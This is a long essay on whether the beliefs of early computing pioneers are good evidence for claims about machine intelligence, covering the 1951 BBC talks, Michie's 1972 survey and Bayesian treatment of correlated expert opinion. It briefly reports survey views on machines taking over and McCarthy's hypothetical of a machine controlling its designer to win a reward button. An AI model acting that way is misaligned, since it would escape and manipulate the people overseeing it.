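# What the Opinions of Early Computer Pioneers Can Prove About Machine Intelligence

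## What does it mean to cite the early pioneers as evidence?

Digital computers appeared in the 1940s, and the people who designed them began almost at once to write about whether such machines could think. People who argue today that a machine can be intelligent, that the brain is itself a computer, or that artificial intelligence (AI) may slip out of human control often cite a founder of computing who already believed it. Some do so only as a courtesy to history, but when they use the founder's opinion as part of their argument, it needs checking like any other evidence.

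People who cite the early pioneers usually name the same few. Alan Turing, an English mathematician, worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and broke German codes during the Second World War. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, shaped the design of the first American electronic computers. Norbert Wiener, at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing on the wartime codes. Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy attended the workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 that launched AI as a field. McCarthy had coined the field's name in the 1955 proposal for the workshop.

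An appeal to these people runs roughly as follows:

1. They understood computers before anyone else did.
2. They believed a certain claim about machine intelligence.
3. Therefore the claim is true, or at least likelier than it would otherwise seem.

Showing that a claim is likelier to be true falls far short of showing that it is true. Concluding that a claim is true because many respected people believed it is called proof by consensus. This can't work as a general rule, because the pioneers believed some things that turned out to be false. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts proposed that each nerve cell works as a logic gate, a component that takes in yes-or-no signals and gives out another. Von Neumann borrowed the idea for his report on EDVAC, an early computer, and described the machine's gates as electronic neurons. The idea was an excellent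 guide to building computers but wrong as neuroscience, and within four years experiments had convinced McCulloch and Pitts themselves that it was wrong, as the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas recounts in a book chapter, Antikythera's *Cybernetics*.

It is more modest, and much better, to conclude that the pioneers' belief in a claim makes it more likely to be true. This holds whenever people in their position would have been more likely to believe the claim if it were true than if it were false. That seems a safe assumption for claims about what a computer can calculate. But knowing how the machine works may have helped the pioneers very little in predicting what computers would be doing in thirty years, or what governments would do with them.

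Some appeals to the pioneers show only that an idea is old and that serious people have held it. This is useful to know when a critic dismisses machine intelligence as a recent marketing invention. *The Mechanical Mind in History* (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008) traces the idea back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that mind is a property of suitably organised matter. But an idea's age is not evidence that it is true, since false ideas such as astrology are even older.

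### Four kinds of claim

The argument also needs to distinguish between four very different kinds of claim that the pioneers made. A possibility claim is that machines can in principle be intelligent. Turing made one on BBC radio in 1951, when he said that a digital computer, "suitably programmed, will behave like a brain" (quoted by Agüera y Arcas in Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*). A date claim is about when something will happen. McCarthy and his co-proposers made one when they promised "a significant advance" from two months' work at Dartmouth. A mechanism claim is about how people will build an intelligent machine. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in 1957, thought that a machine would have to learn from experience to recognise a man from any angle, because he could hardly imagine a program of written rules that would do it. A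 consequence claim is about how intelligent machines will affect human affairs, such as Good's remark in 1965 that the first machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need make.

Evidence for one kind of claim gives little or no support to another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that machines can in principle match people and, if they can, a 10 per cent chance that they will do so within twenty years. The overall chance that machines will match people in that time is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If Turing completely persuades this reader that machines can match people, the overall chance rises only to 10 per cent, because his argument for the possibility gives no reason to change the estimate of how soon it will happen.

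Being right about one question is also weak evidence of being right about the others. McCulloch and Pitts were wrong about how neurons work, but this did not weaken the claim that machines can think, which never depended on neurons being logic gates. The consequences of machine intelligence depend on politics and human choices, where a computer designer has no special authority. Von Neumann understood computers as well as anyone alive in 1950, and that year he was also urging a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, as Agüera y Arcas notes in Antikythera's *No Perfect Heroes or Villains*.

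### The universal machine and the Turing test

People who appeal to Turing today rely heavily on two of his ideas, one a piece of mathematics and the other a proposal.

The mathematics came from a problem in logic. Turing wanted to know whether any mechanical procedure could decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. To answer, he had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and he did so by imagining a machine. A head moves left or right along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A different table gives a different calculation. Turing then saw that one could write the table itself on the tape as a string of symbols. A single machine with a suitable table could then read the description of any other machine and carry out the same calculation. This is the universal machine. An ordinary computer, which runs whatever program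 its owner loads, is a physical version of it with a finite memory instead of an endless tape.

This result implies less about minds than many people suppose. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* the philosopher John Searle, a critic of the view that brains are computers, sets out the part that is hard to dispute: a universal machine can do whatever a person can do by following an explicit procedure, such as long division. Extending this to all of thought takes a further premise. *Computation and the Brain* makes the step carefully, saying that insofar as some mathematical function describes what goes into the brain and what comes out, a Turing machine can mimic the brain, given enough time. The claim depends on there being such a function, and the function must also be computable. Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that some well-defined functions are not. For instance, no program can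 correctly tell of every program whether it will eventually stop. Most people who work on the question doubt that brains do anything uncomputable, but their doubt rests on physics and biology. Turing's theorem doesn't settle the question, and it doesn't help anyone find the right program.

Turing proposed his test in a 1950 paper. A judge converses by text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Turing thought that if the machine keeps up the imitation under sustained questioning, we have no good reason to deny that it is intelligent. This is a suggestion about what should count as evidence, and nobody could prove it as they would a theorem. Turing's support for it therefore doesn't refute a philosopher who thinks that a perfect imitation might still lack understanding. The argument for the test has to be judged on its merits, and it has some. If something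 looks intelligent on every test anyone can devise, a person who calls it unintelligent needs to explain what the word still means.

### A history used as an argument

*Darwin among the Machines* (Dyson, 1997) traces ideas about thinking machines from Hobbes to von Neumann. Its title comes from an essay that Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, published in New Zealand in 1863. George Dyson is a historian of technology, but he also argues that all intelligence is collective, as when a mind emerges from unintelligent neurons, and that a new collective intelligence is emerging from networks of people and machines.

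In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the philosopher Peter Suber calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He says each chapter is mostly about the historical figures and closes with a few reflections in which Dyson draws a lesson for his thesis. Suber finds these reflections intriguing and plausible, but "always brief, sometimes oracular, and not closely tied to evidence in the chapter".

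If that is right, a reader who has just finished a chapter on Leibniz or Turing may assume that they support Dyson's thesis of a collective intelligence of networks. Many of the pioneers he discusses did not hold that thesis. Suber points out that Dyson gives no attention to the stand-alone machine that might pass a Turing test, which is the sort of machine Turing wrote about. A reader who trusts Turing on the possibility of machine intelligence therefore gets no reason from him to believe Dyson's thesis.

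The link to von Neumann is even weaker. Jonathan Weber's Los Angeles Times review, *Evolutionary Idea*, mentions Dyson's speculation that von Neumann, when he died, was thinking about a network design that might come closer to simulating the mind. Dyson may be right, but we need to know what von Neumann believed before we can cite him as an authority, and here we have only a conjecture.

Dyson does offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. He discusses markets, teams of human calculators and the evolution of many-celled organisms, all cases in which a group solves problems that its members cannot. These analogies show that collective problem-solving is common, but they don't settle whether the world's computer networks amount to a mind, which is the question Suber wanted Dyson to argue at length.

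Dyson presents the thesis as a suspicion rather than as proved. "Nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines," he writes in the introduction, in a passage that Third Bit's *Global Intelligence* (2008) reproduces. Suber recommends the book. His only complaint is that the argument is thin, and he allows that this may be unfair because nobody could yet give the thesis a fuller treatment. The biologist Lynn Margulis, writing in Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), was warmer. She liked that Dyson made no attempt to "separate the fables from the facts". That is fair praise for a storyteller, but it is also a reason to be careful about using the story as evidence.

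### What Agüera y Arcas takes from Turing and von Neumann

In the more recent *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that he follows most closely in the footsteps of Turing and von Neumann. He calls both men functionalists, meaning that they defined a thing by what it does and not by what it is made of. His own conclusion, as he told an audience at Harvard, is that brains do not merely resemble computers but "are computers", which he called the premise of computational neuroscience (Harvard Gazette, *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, 2025). A premise is a starting point, so we still need to ask what supports it.

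Much of the book doesn't rely on anyone's authority. The strongest idea it borrows from von Neumann is about reproduction, which Agüera y Arcas explains in the opening chapter, Antikythera's *Origins*. Von Neumann showed how a machine could build something as complicated as itself, which seems paradoxical. In his design, machine A reads a tape of instructions and assembles whatever they describe, and machine B copies the tape. If the tape holds the instructions for building A and B, the whole system can make another of itself, including the tape. Von Neumann published the idea in 1951, before biologists knew the structure of DNA, and living cells turned out to work the same way. DNA is the tape, the enzyme that copies DNA is machine B, and ribosomes, which build proteins to order, are machine A. In 1994 programmers ran a detailed version that he had designed on paper, and it copied itself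 after about 63 billion time steps. Readers can check both the design and the biology, so the argument doesn't depend on von Neumann's fame.

Agüera y Arcas then adds his own experiments, in which he and his colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with thousands of tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The program picked two tapes at random, joined them, ran the result as code that could rewrite itself, then split the halves apart and returned them to the soup. Only 7 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so at first almost nothing happened. After millions of these interactions, tapes that copied themselves appeared and took over. The team got the same basic result in several other programming languages. This is evidence that self-copying programs can arise without a designer where computation is possible. But it bears on the origin of life, and a reader could accept it and still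 doubt that brains are computers.

*In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Agüera y Arcas, Nautilus, 2024) applies the argument to brains with a thought experiment. If one of your neurons were replaced with a tiny computer that responded to every input just as the neuron did, the change would make no difference to the rest of your brain. By the same reasoning, replacing a million neurons, or all of them, would change nothing.

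Much depends on how faithful the replacement is. Agüera y Arcas's account of the brain includes electrical fields and hormones as well as signals between cells, so the little computers would have to handle those too. He can fairly reply that nothing known about hormones rules out simulating them. A harder objection is that the thought experiment, if it works, shows that a computer could do the brain's job, but not that the brain was computing all along. An engineer can replace the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine with a digital controller, and few people would conclude that the weights had been a computer. A thorough functionalist may accept that conclusion, but then the dispute is largely about how broadly to use the word "computer".

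The other main support, the success of language models, did not come from the pioneers. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview with Julien Crockett (2025), Agüera y Arcas says that he had worked on software for predicting the next word and did not expect larger versions to start solving word problems. When they did, he took it as powerful vindication of the hypothesis that brains, too, are predictors. The result is strong evidence that training a machine to predict can produce intelligent behaviour, but weaker evidence about how brains produce it, because two systems can reach similar results in different ways.

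Some appeals to the pioneers' authority do appear in subtitles and publishers' descriptions. *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an extract adapted from Agüera y Arcas's book, has a subtitle saying that Turing and von Neumann "saw it early". In the publisher's description of Dyson's history, visionaries "foresaw" artificial intelligence. People can foresee only what comes about, so these verbs imply that the claim is true while seeming only to report who held it. An editor may well have chosen them. But Agüera y Arcas himself writes, in Antikythera's edition of the book, that Turing "might have been right about everything", praise he gives no one else. By contrast, he says that Wiener overpromised and that McCulloch and Pitts made a false start.

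The two men he follows, Turing and von Neumann, were more guarded than he is on the point that matters most to the book. Turing's sentence about a computer behaving like a brain depended on the condition that real brains are a sort of machine. He asked his listeners to grant that condition, so anyone who quotes the sentence to show that brains are machines is citing him for an assumption. Von Neumann (1958) begins *The Computer and the Brain* by saying that he is neither a neurologist nor a psychiatrist, and that he offers "merely a somewhat systematized set of speculations". The foreword to a later edition, however, credits him with defining "the essential equivalence of the human brain and a computer".

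## Did the pioneers agree with one another?

People who cite "the pioneers" assume that the pioneers shared a view. If only Turing and a few friends held it, citing a whole generation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. We can check how widely the view was held as early as the spring of 1951, when the BBC invited five leading figures in British computing to give a series of radio talks about the new machines.

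### Five talks on the radio

The BBC broadcast the talks between 5 May and 5 June on the Third Programme, its most intellectual station. Each lasted about twenty minutes. No recordings survive, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Allan Jones, 2004) reconstructs the talks from the BBC's transcripts. All five speakers had worked on at least one of Britain's three main computer projects.

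Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, spoke first. He explained that a computer can alter its own instructions during a calculation, which lets it choose between procedures much as a person would when working on paper. He warned listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking for itself, because the programmer had thought everything out beforehand and the machine carried it out "literally and blindly and without thinking". Hartree allowed that a computer playing chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but said that Ada Lovelace's words would still apply. Lovelace had written more than a century earlier about the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage proposed, and Hartree quoted her as saying that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform.

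Max Newman, professor of mathematics at Manchester, spoke three days later. He had taught Turing at Cambridge and worked with him on the German codes. Newman also disliked loose talk about machines making choices. He said a computer "obeys" an instruction only as a train obeys the points that send it to Crewe or to Macclesfield. But he added that a program of moderate length can set off a network of operations so complex that its own author cannot predict the course of the calculation, and that Lovelace's dictum therefore "needs to be received with some reserve". He went no further, saying that the end of his talk was not the place for such a controversial subject.

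Turing took up the subject on 15 May in his script *Can Digital Computers Think?* He says that Lovelace described very well how people used computers in his own day. Mathematicians planned the whole calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about the outcome. But Turing thought people could use computers differently. He noticed that Lovelace's sentence did not contain the word "only", though he granted that the rest of the passage tempts a reader to add it. He agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. A seed comes up whether or not the person who planted it understands germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

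Hartree accepted the dictum, Newman had reservations, and Turing rejected what people usually take it to imply, but all three agreed about what goes on inside the machine. Hartree and Turing differed partly over whether an unforeseen result counts as the machine's own work, which is a question about the meaning of a word. They also differed over whether a programmer has to think out in detail everything the machine will do, which someone could test by writing a program.

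Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Donald Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reports that it eventually played as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel. Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, thought this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Hartree could have replied that Samuel did know how to order the machine to learn. This would keep the dictum true but leave it with little force, because a machine ordered to learn may end up doing things that we don't know how to do.

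The last two speakers hardly touched the question. Freddie Williams, an engineer who had helped to invent the Manchester computer's memory, talked about how to store about half a million 0s and 1s so that the machine could get at them within a thousandth of a second. He compared one solution, a tube of mercury with pulses of sound running down it, to a man who remembers numbers by shouting them at a cliff and repeating the echoes. Maurice Wilkes described how scientists had used EDSAC, the computer he had designed at Cambridge, to study the orbits of minor planets, the structure of stars and the movement of radio waves through the upper atmosphere. He ended by saying that nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge.

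Wilkes had some interest in the larger question, since Jones mentions that he wrote a magazine article at about this time called "Can Machines Think?". But the five, counted as a panel of experts, include one speaker who favoured calling computers potential brains, one who warned against such talk, one who was undecided and two who spoke about other subjects.

Turing knew he was in a minority. He said of the phrase "mechanical brains" that "most scientists probably regard this description as a mere newspaper stunt", though an unnamed mathematician had told him privately that the machines *were* brains. When he guessed what machines would be able to do by the end of the century, he added that there was "plenty of room for" other opinions. Turing had no survey to go on, and he was talking about scientists in general, most of whom had never used a computer. But as an advocate of machine intelligence,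 he had little reason to understate his own support.

### Who thought computers were brains?

The most enthusiastic user of the phrase was Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive who in 1949 published the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the early history of AI, Berkeley expected computers to match human brains quickly and eventually surpass them. But he defined a mechanical brain very loosely, as anything that handles information, moves it from one part of itself to another and has flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from his instructions, using two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers.

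By that definition the possibility claim was already true in 1949, and not very interesting. The founders of AI required more. Herbert Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem in logic, but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or worked out a payroll. Turing wanted a machine to pass his test. Berkeley, Simon and Turing would all have said that machines can think, but each would have meant something different, so it is a mistake to count their answers as votes for one claim.

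It is also easy to count too many pioneers as opponents of machine intelligence. Hartree objected to talk of electronic brains, and von Neumann avoided calling computers brains even though he borrowed other words from biology. In his last lectures, von Neumann argued that real neurons mix digital and analogue methods, and so are not equivalent to a computer's switches. That difference between brains and 1950s computers does not rule out an intelligent machine of some other design. Turing accepted what he called the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain", which was that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. So a pioneer who rejected the label may only have meant that it did not fit the machines of the day.

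### Moore's chart

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a Dartmouth participant, made a similar point in a 1961 panel discussion. Luke Muehlhauser quotes it at length in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Shannon said that a mathematician friend, Ed Moore, had once shown him a chart that arranged computer scientists by how much they thought computers resembled brains or could be said to think. It ran from people on the far right who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people on the far left who felt that computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center".

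Shannon thought many of the differences arose because people failed to distinguish between the computers then used as working tools, the experimental programs of the time, and the machines of later generations. His own view depended on which he was discussing. He accepted Turing's argument that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But someone would first have to describe the brain completely, which nobody could do, and the imitation would generally run much more slowly than the original. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer.

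The chart would be valuable evidence if we had it, and Muehlhauser ends his study by asking whether anyone still has a copy. Without it, we know that Moore saw a wide range of opinion among the people working with computers, but not how many of them held each view.

In the same discussion, McCarthy and Minsky, two of the founders of AI, tried to win over a sceptic, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. Pierce had said he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and "almost completely false". Minsky said that the IBM 704, a computer already on the market, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He was readier to bet that the 704 could learn to read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do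 we have to wait?" and told McCarthy that he was not at all converted.

Pierce complained that optimism is very easy because no one can prove that something will not happen in the future. He did not say that an intelligent machine was impossible. His complaint counts against citing the period as one of general confidence. Some of the most prominent people in AI were confident, and Minsky said that year that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. But their circle was small, and doubters were easy to find inside computing, as well as outside it, where critics included the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Shannon, who was probably better known than either Minsky or Simon, considered in 1963 the worry that machines might become cleverer than people and take over. He called it a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

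J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, is hard to place on Moore's line. His widely read 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He accepted that machines might later do the thinking alone, and cited a study group for the US Air Force which estimated that machines would first do militarily significant thinking in about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. But he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", and expected those years to be intellectually the most exciting in history.

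Someone could accurately quote Licklider either as a believer in machine intelligence or as an advocate of keeping people in charge. He differed from Minsky mainly over what was worth building first, and he declined to give a date for machine intelligence.

### The one early poll

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by calling it absurd to take a Gallup poll on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think" to settle whether machines can think. A poll of experts can't settle the question either, but it shows what they believed much better than a collection of famous quotations does. Nobody seems to have taken such a poll in the 1950s or 1960s. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 19 known surveys about when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972.

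Michie published that first survey in *Nature* in February 1973. The article describes his respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", and gives few other details about them. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) adds some background from archives. In June 1972 Michie had given two copies of his own questionnaire to each participant at a small meeting in Italy, one for the first day and one for the last. He later used the same questions for the larger group. He asked when there would be machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years, and when industry would see significant benefits. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, unaffected or left to atrophy, and how great the risk was that machines would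 eventually take over.

Michie printed the dates only as a graph. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) has them in a table, from which Muehlhauser takes the percentages below. These add up to 101, presumably because of rounding.

| Expected wait for adult human-level intelligence | Share of answers | Calendar date | Position in late 2026 |
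|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong, though "about 50 years" may prove close |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not refuted |

*Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes these answers differently. It states that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, and then that they were divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Both statements can't be right, because if about a third chose 20 years, far fewer than "almost all" expected a longer wait. The percentages support the even split. The first statement was probably meant to be that almost everyone expected to wait *at least* twenty years, since very few can have chosen five or ten. Katja Grace's (2015) *Michie and overoptimism*, also written for AI Impacts, fits this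 reading. She observed that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong, as one would expect if 27 per cent had named a date up to 1992.

AI Impacts gives the median answer as fifty years, or 2022. That is correct for the answers people ticked, but it may overstate how long they expected to wait. Grace counts only five possible answers on the form, and points out that someone who expected it to take thirty-five years might have rounded up to fifty. If the views of the middle 32 per cent were in fact spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median person would be 23 percentage points (50 − 27) into that group, or 23/32 of the way through it. The median would then be 20 + 30 × 23/32, or about 42 years, which means 2014. Either way, half of the people in or near the field in 1972 expected to wait about four decades or longer.

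### How the poll compares with the famous forecasts

The best-known forecasts of the period were much bolder. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an even more ambitious milestone to about 1994. Simon's forecast and Good's first guess would both have fallen in the most optimistic group on Michie's form, along with about a quarter of the respondents.

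The poll also includes more people than the famous record. Grace counts 63 answers to Michie's question about dates. Besides the poll, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's database of AI predictions has only eleven from before 1980. A twelfth entry repeats the Michie poll under the names of two people who reprinted it, which makes one piece of evidence look like two.

Published forecasts may be bolder than the average opinion. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Muehlhauser reports Grace's concern that short predictions are more likely to be published. A researcher who thinks something will take seventy years, or has no idea, rarely writes an article about it. Grace also suspects that optimists are more likely to join the field. This second bias would affect Michie's respondents too, which makes their caution more striking.

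But Michie took his poll in 1972, sixteen years after Dartmouth, and opinion may well have cooled by then. An article from *Science*, reprinted in the AI researchers' newsletter SIGART (1973), said that the field had "outlived the excess optimism" of its early years. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill had just written a damaging official report on AI research. If Michie had sent out his form in 1960, the answers might have been much closer to Simon's, but there is no way to find out now.

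Michie also did not explain how he chose the 67 people he polled, and Muehlhauser notes that Michie seems not to have asked how confident they were. The results do not distinguish someone who was certain of twenty years from someone who thought it slightly more likely than fifty. Michie himself said that there was no objective basis for forecasting and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

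The scoring depends a little on what "adult human level" means. In late 2026 computers do many kinds of intellectual work better than most people, but they still can't do everything that people can. The milestone has not arrived on a strict definition, but on a loose one it arrived a few years ago, and those who meant "in about fifty years" were close. The 42 per cent who chose more than fifty years do well on the strict definition, but they took little risk, since their answer covered every date from 2023 on. It apparently also covered "never", because the published results have no separate category for that answer.

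### Would machines take over?

Most of Michie's respondents thought that success in developing machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it atrophy. But they were divided on the risk that machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Of those who answered that question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

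Both sides of a present argument can use this result, and both can misuse it. Nearly half of the people who answered in 1972 thought the risk was at least substantial, so it is hard to call fear of losing control a recent fashion. But about half saw next to nothing to worry about, so the result doesn't show that the founders of the field as a group warned us either. Michie did not report how many people skipped the question. He asked about an "ultimate" takeover without giving a date, so a person could call the risk substantial and still think it was far off.

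### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy explained his position in a letter to Michie on 21 April 1972, before the meeting in Italy. He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way, but he would not say when, since it might take five years or five hundred. He thought somebody first had to make some fundamental discoveries, and that most likely nobody had even identified the fundamental problems yet.

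Muehlhauser had found no source for McCarthy's "five to 500 years" earlier than 1977. The letter shows that he was using it by 1972. But according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded his AI project at Stanford in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If so, he had changed his mind by 1972, and anyone who cites him on timing should say which year they are quoting.

He did not expect people and machines to work as equal partners for long, because a machine that equalled a person would become much more intelligent as soon as the next generation of computers came out. Licklider's partnership might therefore be short. McCarthy was fairly relaxed about controlling machines. He thought machines were unlikely to develop a human desire for freedom or power unless someone deliberately programmed it in, that people could devise adequate safeguards, and that policy could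 wait until researchers knew more.

McCarthy and Turing agreed that machines could outdo people, but they held rather different ideas of how to get there. McCarthy wanted researchers to understand the nature of intelligence and then write programs accordingly. He thought a system that improved itself in ways nobody understood could be dangerous without precautions. For example, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. Turing, by contrast, had told his radio audience that programming a machine to think should be close to teaching, and that we should be pleased when the machine surprises us.

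Disagreement about methods was widespread. The 1973 *Science* article reported substantial disputes over which lines of research would prove most fruitful, and said that even ardent supporters of AI admitted it had no agreed theoretical basis. So there was no consensus on mechanism claims. There was none on date claims either. Answers in 1972 ranged from twenty years or less to more than fifty, and Licklider and McCarthy both declined to choose between a few years and five centuries. The only people polled about loss of control split about evenly.

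The possibility claim had much wider support. Turing, Shannon, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy all accepted some version of it, and Pierce, the sceptic on the panel, did not deny it. This consensus is less impressive than it looks, because Turing and Shannon both made their argument conditional on the brain being a machine, McCarthy said "probably", and Michie did not ask the question separately. Most of those who agreed had also chosen to work on intelligent machines. In 1951, Turing thought that most scientists were against him.

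## When is agreement among experts evidence?

Most of the pioneers who wrote about whether machines can be intelligent thought they can. A reader who began with doubts can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much this should change their view, if they can supply a few numbers.

The tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. When new evidence comes in, the reader should update like this:

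new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a computing pioneer had a 60 per cent chance of believing that machines can be intelligent if this is true, and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. His belief then has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 4 should move to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 per cent.

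These figures are only illustrative, but the ratio always depends on how much the truth of the claim affected whether the pioneer believed it. If he was so fond of machines that he had a 90 per cent chance of believing the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, and his opinion should not change anyone's view of the claim, however brilliant he was.

### Eight opinions or one?

Now suppose a writer names eight pioneers who believed the claim, and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the opinions are independent, the ratios multiply to 256. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 64:1, and the probability from 20 per cent to about 98 per cent.

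Independence here means that, once we know the truth, learning that one expert got it wrong doesn't make it more likely that another did. Independent experts may still agree most of the time. Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six will agree at least two thirds of the time, just because both are reliable.

At the other extreme, all eight may be repeating one argument that seven of them never checked. The reader has then heard only one opinion, which raises the probability to just 33 per cent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) illustrates this in *Experts* with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but counting their opinions adds no evidence to his. Hearing a rumour from a fourth person also adds no evidence if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

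Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. For two experts, X and Y, the ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second fraction:

(chance that Y agrees with X if X is right) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong)

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the joint ratio is the same as for X alone. The ratio is also unchanged if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when X is wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he had some chance of noticing that X was wrong.

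Most groups of experts lie somewhere between these extremes. One way to estimate the result is to treat each opinion as a reading from an instrument that makes random errors. If there are n instruments, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then the average of all the readings is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the opinions of eight pioneers have a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to 8/5.2, or about 1.54, independent opinions. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by 2^1.54, or about 2.9, which raises the probability to about 42 per cent.

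| Correlation between errors | Effective number of opinions | Odds rise by a factor of | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 26 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Even a small correlation between experts' opinions makes their agreement much weaker evidence, and adding more experts helps little. With a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent opinions can never rise above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so the agreement of a thousand pioneers would bring the probability only to 44 per cent.

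The formula is exact when the signals follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, are equally strong and are all equally correlated with one another. It is only a rough guide to the pioneers' opinions, because some pioneers knew far more than others and some pairs worked much more closely together. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, so the 0.6 is a guess.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

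In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that supports relying on majority opinion. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the votes are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right two times in three, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time in a group of three, 86 per cent in a group of nine, and almost always in a group of 101.

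Condorcet's jury theorem works because independent errors tend to cancel out, while the truth influences everyone in the same direction. But the effect reverses if the voters do worse than chance. If each is right only one time in three, the majority in a group of nine is right just 14 per cent of the time, and a larger group does even worse. So before applying the theorem to the pioneers, we would need to know that they were better than chance on the question.

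The votes must also be independent, or nearly so. Philosophers have argued over whether a majority in their own subject is more likely to be right than its individual members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that neither side had estimated how much dependence between votes reduces the majority's reliability. People who cite the pioneers haven't estimated this either.

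Finally, the theorem applies to a vote of the whole group. Eight supporters are a majority of fifteen but a small minority of a hundred, and a list of quotations does not show how large the group was.

### What the pioneers had in common

The pioneers were far from independent. Many had met through wartime work on codes or at the Dartmouth workshop, and most read the same few papers, so errors could spread among them. Von Neumann took the mistaken idea that neurons are logic gates from McCulloch and Pitts, so treating the three men's views as separate evidence for it would have meant counting the same mistake three times.

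Still, a person can learn an idea from someone else and judge it for himself. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objected to Goldman that an opinion can add evidence even when it isn't independent. Jennifer Lackey made a similar objection in a 2013 book chapter, and Barnett discusses it using the example of a logic exam. You are stuck on a question and peek at your neighbours' answers. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems natural to count this as one against one.

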